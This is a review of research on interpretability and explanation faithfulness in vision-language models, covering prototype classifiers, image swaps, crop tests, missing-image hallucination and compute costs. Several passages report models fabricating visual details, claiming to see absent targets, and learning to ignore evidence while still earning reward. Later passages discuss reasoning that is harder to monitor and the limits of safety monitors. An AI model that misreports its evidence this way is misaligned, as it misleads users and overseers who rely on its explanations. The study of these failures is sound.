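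The loss in accuracy is usually small. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, ProtoFM with DINOv2 reached 86.3%, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same encoder. It did better than the linear classifier on car models (92.4% against 88.2%). For detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with an encoder trained on such images, ProtoFM had an AUC of 86.1, compared with 88.4 for the linear classifier.

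Turbé and colleagues tested the explanations on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds whose body parts are exactly labelled. In the table, correctness measures how well the explanation reflects the model's behaviour when a part is removed. Contrastivity measures whether the explanation identifies the parts that distinguish species, and consistency measures whether each prototype always corresponds to the same body part.

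| Classifier | Overall | Correctness | Contrastivity | Consistency | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 6 |

PIP-Net would look best to a person because its explanations are short and its prototypes perfectly consistent, but they failed completely to identify the parts that distinguish the species. ProtoViT scores well on correctness and contrastivity but has hundreds of prototypes that move between body parts. ProtoFM has the best balance, though its overall score includes classification accuracy, and it is slightly behind ProtoViT on correctness, the measure closest to faithfulness.

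Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the prototypes matched human concepts by having people look at 50 random bird photographs for each of 77 prototypes. On average, 86% of a prototype's photographs fitted a single category, and for 17 prototypes all of them did. One prototype responded to writing in the image, such as a photographer's signature, and another to people. Neither is a sound basis for identifying a bird. Finding such prototypes is useful because a developer could remove them and retrain the classifier.

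The sum over prototypes is exact, but it explains only the last step. The frozen encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a prototype that matches a patch on the beak may be responding partly to something elsewhere in the picture. Turbé and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations help anyone, such as a radiologist deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, which they say would need a much more complex user study.

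## What a model says about its own answer

ProtoFM's explanation is part of the calculation that produces its prediction. An LMM's explanation of its own answer is just more output, and it may not describe what led to the answer.

### Rationales, boxes and crops

The most common form of self-explanation is a written rationale, such as "the sign is red, so the car has to stop". If the colour mattered, changing the sign's colour in the image should change both the rationale and the answer. A rationale can influence the answer only if the model generates the rationale first.

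A model can also write the coordinates of a point or box to show what part of the image it relied on. That region is evidence of what caused the answer only if it passes a deletion test. A correct location isn't enough, because the model may use different computations to find the box and to produce the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, could still judge whether one object was to the left of another when it could rarely draw a correct box around the object. For the same reason, AnswerMap's agreement with the model's own point is weak evidence of what the answer depended on.

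Some LMMs crop and enlarge parts of the image while they reason, which researchers call "thinking with images". Each crop comes back to the model as new image tokens. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a faithful crop should contain enough information to answer the question, and that the model's answer should depend on it. Researchers can check the first by showing another model only the crop, and the second by swapping in a crop of the wrong region.

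### Swapping the image after the reasoning

Reasoning models often write sentences like "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model then looks at the image again. They made 800 pairs of very similar images from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level questions. In each pair, a small visual difference changes the answer to the same question.

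1. The model reasons about the first image and reaches an answer.
2. The researchers replace the image with the second one, keep the question and the reasoning, and add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again."
3. The model continues writing. If it uses the new image, it should correct its answer.

The table shows average accuracy in normal use and after the swap, for the instruction-tuned and reasoning variants of six models.

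| Model | Instruction-tuned, normal → swapped (%) | Drop (points) | Reasoning, normal → swapped (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 22.5 | 76.0 → 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 17.9 | 84.9 → 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 → 49.6 | 20.9 | 81.1 → 26.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 19.9 | 88.8 → 34.1 | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3 → 29.0 | 34.3 | 79.9 → 19.6 | 60.3 |
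| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 → 21.4 | 27.0 | 69.8 → 27.4 | 42.4 |

The reasoning variants lost 1.6 to 2.7 times as much accuracy as their instruction-tuned counterparts. The gap was smaller for two older reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 21.8 and 29.3 points, compared with 19.3 for the original. The paper defines normal accuracy as accuracy on the second image, but its normal accuracy figures match those it reports elsewhere for the first. Using the second-image figures would change each drop by at most 6.3 points, too little to affect the conclusion.

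A model's sentence about checking the image is therefore poor evidence that the model has checked it. Shi and colleagues also swapped the image at points where the models had written such a sentence unprompted, and accuracy was similar or lower.

The experiment suggests that the written rationale strongly influences the answer, since the model keeps following it when the image contradicts it. Accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. Reasoning variants usually produce more text, which may explain much of their larger drop. The experiment doesn't show that the original reasoning didn't use the image.

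The models could still use the new image when a user told them to. When the user asked in a separate message for another look, the largest reasoning model's accuracy recovered from 34.1% to 85.4%. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, because the user's message increased attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own sentence did. But attention also started lower in the user-message condition. At one of the four layers they examined in the largest model, it ended almost the same in both conditions (1.20 and 1.21 on their scale), despite the 51-point gap in accuracy.

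A direct intervention gives better evidence that attention plays some part. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised the 8B reasoning model's post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss.

### Comparing two photographs

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests whether models can find the differences between two nearly identical photographs, a task that is hard to do from general knowledge. It has 3,000 pairs, made by recolouring, removing or moving objects. It distinguishes two failures. In "perceptual blindness", the model's attention map shows almost nothing at the changed region, and the model guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the right region but describes the change wrongly.

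The second failure is harder to establish than the first, because a model can attend to the right region without encoding the detail. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the correct colour in the model's activations and show that the text did not reflect it.

The benchmark also includes two questions about each pair, one on whether the images are the same and one on whether they are different. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave contradictory answers on 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones, and GPT-4o on 5.0% and 22.8%. The paper takes this as a sign that models guess when the difference is hard to see. But several open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs, with InternVL2.5-8B's rate falling from 32.5% to 12.5%. A model that never detects the difference can consistently answer that the images are the same, so a low contradiction rate doesn't necessarily mean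 that a model perceives the images well.

On pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V detected a change 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the actual changes. Detecting a change is easier than describing all of them, so the gap may not come from unfaithful reasoning. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to review and refine its own answer lowered its reasoning score from 29.5% to 27.7%, which fits the image-swap result. SAGE raised the score to 33.7% without training, by strengthening attention to the image and favouring words that become less likely when the relevant region is masked.

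### Crops the model describes wrongly

Liu and colleagues tested two models that crop images, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced each crop with one from another part of the image that had little or no overlap with the original (an IoU of at most about 0.1). Accuracy hardly changed, and sometimes rose slightly. When they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy fell much more.

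This result could mean that the model ignores its crops, or that it detects when a crop is wrong and uses the full image instead, which is still in its input. The comparison with text is also uneven, because a mistake in the text can point directly to a wrong answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, separated the two explanations by looking at what the models wrote next. On V\*, they replaced the first crop with a crop showing the target object, a random crop without it, or a plain black image. Another model then judged whether the response described the target as visible. FaithTwI is their own model.

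| Model | Target shown, but model denied it (%) | Random crop, but model reported target (%) | Black image, but model reported target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.1 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

DeepEyes reported seeing the target almost every time, even when the image was black, so it evidently wasn't detecting wrong crops. CodeV rarely reported seeing it, although its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region. A crop in the right place can therefore look like a good explanation even when the model writes that the evidence isn't there.

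The crops also contributed little to the answers. Access to the cropping tool raised the accuracy of DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV by at most 3.0 points on V\* and two sets of high-resolution images, and sometimes lowered it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model learns to ignore its crops when it can earn the reward for a correct answer without them.

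### When the image is missing

A model that reports its evidence truthfully should at least indicate when it has no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases much more often than normal findings.

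These descriptions looked like the ones the models write for real images, so a reader can't tell from a rationale whether there was a picture. A model may also answer without relying on a picture it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to label the ones that probably didn't rely on it, then tests whether probes can recover those labels from the model's internal activations. The labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image, because it could reach the same answer in different ways in the two runs.

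A model should notice when an input is missing and also know whether it matters. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten LMMs to predict how their answers would change if they received a missing input. For example, a model listed a film's genres from the plot summary alone. It then stated which genres it would list if it also had the poster, and whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction. They also ran the test with the text missing instead of the poster.

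The table gives medians across models and types of missing input. The last column shows how many of the changed answers came with a warning that the input was insufficient.

| Task | Predicted to change (%) | Actually changed (%) | Changes with a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from plot and poster | 9.6 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| Whether a function is odd or even | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
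| Driving questions, with half the camera views missing | 1.8 | 28.7 | 58.6 |

The actual rate of change was higher than the predicted one in 78 of 80 comparisons, and equal in the other two. On the two mathematical tasks, the text and image contain the same information, so predicting no change is reasonable, but the answers changed because the models couldn't read both formats equally well.

Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which said that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two of the models raised the median predicted rate for film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. The genre test is also strict, since adding one genre counts as a change, but a more lenient rule lowered the actual rate only to 62.9%.

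The models were better at identifying where the evidence was. On the driving questions, Javadov and colleagues divided the six camera views into two sets, only one of which contained the annotated evidence. When a model's statements implied that one set alone would have led to its answer, that set was the annotated one 97.3% of the time. When the researchers identified the decisive set by removing each set in turn, it was the annotated one only 86.9% of the time. The statements may therefore reflect where a good answer should come from rather than where the model's answer came from, which would make them plausible but not faithful. These results come from only 55 questions.

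### High scores without much of the image

Language priors also affect benchmark scores. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks when given no images. That range overstates the role of language because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy.

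Still, chance can't explain all the correct answers. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, compared with 76.0% with them and about 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The questions must contain patterns that give away many of the answers.

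Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess usually lowered its accuracy. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models answered correctly when given neither the image nor a prompt to guess. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck and keeps those where their priors lead to the wrong answer, so the new score probably understates how well GPT-5.1 uses images.

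Models may need the image, but only a small part of it. Lan, Walter and their colleagues randomly removed 75% of the image tokens, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4B Qwen3 model. With no image, most models' accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. For LLaVA-1.5, the remaining quarter is 144 tokens spread across the picture, which is often enough to recognize a kitchen or a large dog.

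The encoder mixes information between patches, and deleted tokens can also leave traces in the remaining ones, so the researchers edited the images too. When they blacked out the exact shape of an object, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered that it was present in 94% of cases, compared with 99% before. The black shape could reveal the object, and covering its whole bounding box lowered the rate further, to 84%. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models tested still answered that the original was present in 27% to 63% of cases. Their confidence often fell, but not by enough to change their answers.

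A high score on POPE doesn't show that a model identifies objects from their own pixels. If a model outputs "Yes, there is a fork. I can see it beside the plate," the answer may have come mainly from the table setting. The explanation could describe the picture correctly and still omit the main cause of the answer.

### Training models to use the evidence

Zhao and colleagues trained FaithTwI on questions for which a correct crop helps the current version of the model. They keep a question if

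accuracy(image and correct crop) − accuracy(image alone) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. As the model improves, it can answer more questions without cropping, so the selection changes during training. They also reward correct answers without a crop when the model can answer reliably that way, and include questions whose evidence they have hidden, so that the right response is to say that there is no way to tell.

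FaithTwI correctly reported whether the target was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes and 55.2% for CodeV. Cropping also improved its score more than it improved theirs. On 8K images, FaithTwI scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it.

Most of the improvement in describing crops seems to come from an earlier stage, when the model was trained on 1,000 worked examples. Their reasoning describes each crop accurately, and some show the model identifying a crop that missed the target and trying again. Without the question selection and the extra reward, accuracy at recognizing the target was still 91.9%. Without the worked examples, it was 51.9%, and the model reported targets that weren't there in 96.3% of random crops, though it still answered 88.0% of V\* questions correctly. The paper's description of its method as improving faithfulness without direct supervision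 of the reasoning applies only to the later stage.

A model can describe a crop correctly without relying on it, and Zhao and colleagues say that these scores don't measure the crop's effect on the final answer. Liu and colleagues target the crop's content more directly, rewarding a model when its crops alone are sufficient for a judge to answer the question and when the crops are as small as possible. They report much better faithfulness, but one of their measures is sufficiency, which is also part of the reward, so we should expect some improvement on it.

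The masking experiment in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* is still the strongest evidence that a model can depend on the region it consults. Masking the regions it attended to lowered its V\* score by 47.3 points, against 6.1 for random masking. The model first writes what it needs to check, and a separate component uses that text to decide where to attend. During training, correct answers earned an extra reward when this attention matched a map that a version of SigLIP produced for the same text. The written step can therefore guide the search, but the experiment masked the regions the component attended to rather than the objects named in the rationale, so it doesn't test the text itself.

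## What size and closed access make harder

Larger models have more parts to explain, and experiments on them take more computing time. Their mechanisms may also differ from those researchers found in smaller models. If a model is closed, outside researchers can't examine its parts at all.

### The number of parts

Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 attention heads, few enough for a researcher to inspect one by one. Feature dictionaries are far larger. The transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained for Gemma-3-4B have 64 entries for each of the 2,560 dimensions of the residual stream, which makes 163,840 entries per layer and about 5.6 million over 34 layers. Each entry needs 2,560 weights to read from the residual stream and another 2,560 to write to it, so the transcoders have about 28.5 billion weights in total, roughly seven times as many as the model they are meant to explain.

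Gemma-3 turns each image into 256 tokens. With only 48 features active per token in each of 34 layers, the image alone produces 48 × 34 × 256 = 417,792 active features. To get a readable graph, Yang and colleagues add nodes only until the graph accounts for 80% of the influence on the output, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. People then have to name and group these features, and the other 20% of the influence stays unexplained.

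### What the experiments cost

Knocking out each of 1,152 heads for each word of a 100-word answer takes 115,200 interventions. *AnswerMap* reports that the 65 runs needed for an occlusion map took 1.80 seconds with Qwen3-VL-4B on one A100 GPU, or about 0.028 seconds each. At that speed, the knockouts would take 53 minutes for one answer and 37 days for a thousand answers.

This is why WISH estimates the effects of heads from gradients. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change to one head while the others keep working, so it can easily miss two heads that carry the same information. Testing every pair of heads directly would take 662,976 runs for a single word.

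Searching for heads by patching also takes a lot of compute. Gandikota and colleagues patched each of the 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of runs, or 230,400 patched runs for one search, and they needed separate searches for binding, relay and gaze heads. Gandikota and Bau's gaze score took only 3,000 ordinary runs, six on each of 500 comic strips, because one run shows the attention of every head. The gaze score found many of the same gaze heads, but the patching search produced a smaller set with more effect on the letter task.

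The next table compares how much computation it takes to make one map. The RISE times are estimates that assume RISE takes as long per masked image as occlusion does.

| Method | Runs per map | Qwen3-VL-4B (seconds) | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 1 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| T-MM (gradients) | 1 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| AnswerMap | 16 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | 1.80 | 5.90 |
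| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 110 to 220 | 360 to 730 |

AnswerMap is slower than T-MM on the small model but slightly faster on the large one. T-MM needs up to 47% more memory on the 4B model because it has to store gradients.

The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. "30B-A3B" means about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The timings are therefore a poor guide to how long the same work would take on a dense 30-billion-parameter model, which has no experts.

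Dictionaries take much more compute to set up. Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on 360,000 examples, using eight H100 GPUs for about 60 hours, or 480 GPU-hours. An attribution graph for a simple question about an image then takes 20 minutes on one GPU, but finding out what the graph's features respond to takes about 20 GPU-hours per 1,000 features. At 1,000 features per graph, this work uses as much compute as the training after about 24 graphs.

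If the number of dictionary entries per dimension stays the same, transcoders grow roughly in proportion to the model. A model ten times as large would need transcoders with around 285 billion weights, and training them on the same data might take 4,800 GPU-hours. Larger dictionaries could also need more data. A big laboratory can afford this, but many university groups can't. Human labour may be the tighter limit for both. Yang and colleagues say the effort of finding circuits by hand made it difficult to evaluate their method quantitatively.

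### From 2 billion to 32 billion parameters

Gandikota and Bau repeated their comic-strip test on four sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table shows how many gaze heads they had to redirect for the best result, and how often the model then described the target panel.

| Model | Heads at the peak | Gaze heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
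| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |

The best number of heads rises with model size, but accuracy doesn't. Part of the rise is because larger models have more heads, with 448 in the 2B model and 4,096 in the 32B model. But the best number also grew as a share of all heads, from about 2% to 12%.

The figures for random heads in the two smallest models are far below the 16.7% expected by chance, probably because redirecting those heads often made the models write unusable text, which counts as wrong. So the gap between gaze heads and random heads isn't a reliable way to compare the four sizes either.

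These results show that larger models also have gaze heads, at least within this family. They aren't enough to predict what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because they cover only four sizes from one developer, and each accuracy is the best result from a sweep over numbers of heads. The drop at 32B could mean that a small set of heads has less control in larger models, or that the gaze score ranks heads less accurately in those models.

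It is also unclear why the 32B model needs so many heads. Gandikota and colleagues note that individual gaze heads specialize in different content, such as colours, objects or mood, and a larger model may have room for more specialized heads. Alternatively, many heads may do the same job. Redirecting all 500 together can't distinguish between these explanations.

The smallest Qwen3-VL model depends on the relay heads and the largest doesn't, which is some evidence of redundancy in the larger model. If larger models generally have more backup routes, blocking one group of heads will reveal less about those models, even when they normally rely on that group.

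Methods that only change the image seem to transfer more easily. AnswerMap agreed with the model's own pointing almost equally well at all three sizes, with an AUC of 0.824 for the 4B model, 0.823 for the 8B and 0.813 for the 30B-A3B. Deleting the region it found changed 53.4% of correct TextVQA answers at 4B, 51.1% at 8B and 45.8% at 30B-A3B. The larger models may be less affected by damage to the image, since deleting the region found by occlusion also changed fewer answers, falling from 48.8% at 4B to 45.0% at 30B-A3B.

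### Which models researchers have studied

A mechanism found in one model may be missing or work differently in another of similar size. Attention sinks have little effect on the output of most LMMs but a large effect on that of Gemma-4. Copying a single token's vector transferred a clear pointer in LLaVA-OneVision but not in Gemma-3 or Idefics3. The layer whose attention best locates objects also varies between models. Researchers must therefore repeat their tests for each family as well as each size.

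The table lists some of the broadest or most detailed studies from 2025 and 2026.

| Study | Method | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | traced circuits | Gemma-3-4B |
| Zhang and colleagues | edited the keys of attention sinks | ten models, 2B to 12B |
| Gandikota and Bau | redirected heads | Qwen3-VL, 2B to 32B; six others, 3B to 13B |
| Gandikota and colleagues | copied activations | Qwen3-VL, 2B to 32B; five others, 7B to 12B |
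| Krojer and colleagues | matched image tokens to words | 15 models, including two above 30B |
| *AnswerMap* | showed parts of the image | Qwen3-VL-4B, 8B and 30B-A3B; InternVL3.5-8B |
| Shi and colleagues | swapped the image after the reasoning | Qwen3-VL, 8B to 235B-A22B; ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B; Kimi-VL-A3B; others |

In these studies, the largest model in which researchers intervened on selected attention heads has 32 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would be about 30 times as large. The 235-billion-parameter model is much closer to that size, but the evidence about it comes mainly from its answers, and researchers measured its attention at only four layers.

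Mixture-of-experts models appear only in the last two rows of the table, where the main experiments don't require looking inside the model. Methods that do look inside may have to be adapted for these models. Copying an activation can cause the router to choose different experts, so the effect of a patch may reflect both the copied information and a change in which weights the model uses. Gradients describe small changes and can miss a sudden switch between experts. Researchers who train transcoders also have to decide whether to imitate each expert separately or the whole layer.

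Developers of the strongest deployed systems generally don't publish those systems' sizes or architectures, so outsiders can't say exactly how large the gap is between them and open models. Open models are most useful as a source of hypotheses. If binding heads occur in several open families, looking for them in a closed model is reasonable, but only someone with access to its activations could look.

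### Models behind an API

Outside researchers can still change a closed model's input and watch its output. *AnswerMap* includes examples from GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model available through an API. In one example, the query named a truck with the number 14 on a snow bank. A map from an 8 × 8 grid took 16 calls and covered two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids took 58 calls and narrowed the map to the correct truck.

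The examples show that the method runs on a closed model, but the deletion tests covered only open models. A deletion test would also work through the API, because it requires only an edited image and a second answer. Without that test, a map that highlights the correct truck is only plausible evidence of what GPT-6-sol used, like an attention map that highlights the right object.

Even this method requires the provider to expose the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the API returned only text, a researcher could estimate them by asking about each strip repeatedly and counting the answers. Estimating a probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence can take 96 samples, so 16 strips could require 1,536 calls for one map.

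A closed model's developer can use every method that works on an open one. In 2024, Anthropic reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both text and images, including one that was active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it. This was an early sign that dictionary methods could find shared visual and verbal concepts in a large commercial model. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also lists a small update on visual features from October 2025. Outsiders can't repeat such experiments on the same model, so they depend on what the developer chooses to test and publish.

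The difference in access may become more important for written explanations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly concerned that people will be less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

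Masking parts of an image doesn't rely on written reasoning, so it should still work. But it can show only which parts of the image change the answer when masked, not whether a model misread a sign or read it correctly but didn't use it.

### Whether to settle for partial explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating networks' internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

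In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve particular problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

One argument for partial explanations is that developers can't wait for a complete theory of the network. They already need to investigate cases in which models behaved badly, and Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in the context influenced its decision. Narrow questions are also easier to test. For example, researchers can test whether a medical model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray without knowing what every feature in the model means. They can mask the label on a few hundred images and compare the results with those from masking an equally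 large area elsewhere.

But a narrow explanation can miss a mechanism that nobody thought to look for. In the panel task, a monitor that tracked only Qwen3-VL-8B's gaze heads would have missed the other route from the image to the answer. Such explanations are most dangerous when people use them to show that a model *isn't* doing something, because people then need some confidence that they have checked every way the model could do it.

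The field may also be giving up on complete accounts too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can directly understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Much of the evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes the lack of interpretable neurons to problems with the architecture and weak interpretability tools. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

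If this holds generally, researchers could skip training a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute. But it is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that people understood individual units no better in larger vision models or in those trained on more data. Architecture may matter more than scale, but names for neurons in two other ImageNet classifiers also explained very little of the neurons' activation.

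Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire provided more evidence the following month. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. They tested sparsity on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by keeping the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token. The model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

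Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in response to two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

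Even if every neuron is easy to interpret, a complete account of a model may still be too long to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need per token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models (270 million and 27 billion parameters), the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families, though in Granite it grew only by a factor of 1.4 between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

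A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need 79 hours to examine a single token. AI agents could do much of this work, but people would still have to check the agents' descriptions and work out how the neurons interact.

Mixture-of-experts models may also look simpler than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The analysis didn't check for this effect in the model Goodfire used.

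These measurements concern text, so they don't show how many neurons an image token needs. They also measure how well a model predicts tokens in general, which is a demanding standard for explaining one answer. Yang and colleagues accounted for 80% of the influence on an output with fewer than 2,000 features, although they had to freeze the attention weights. Researchers may therefore be able to explain a single answer almost completely long before they can fully explain the model.
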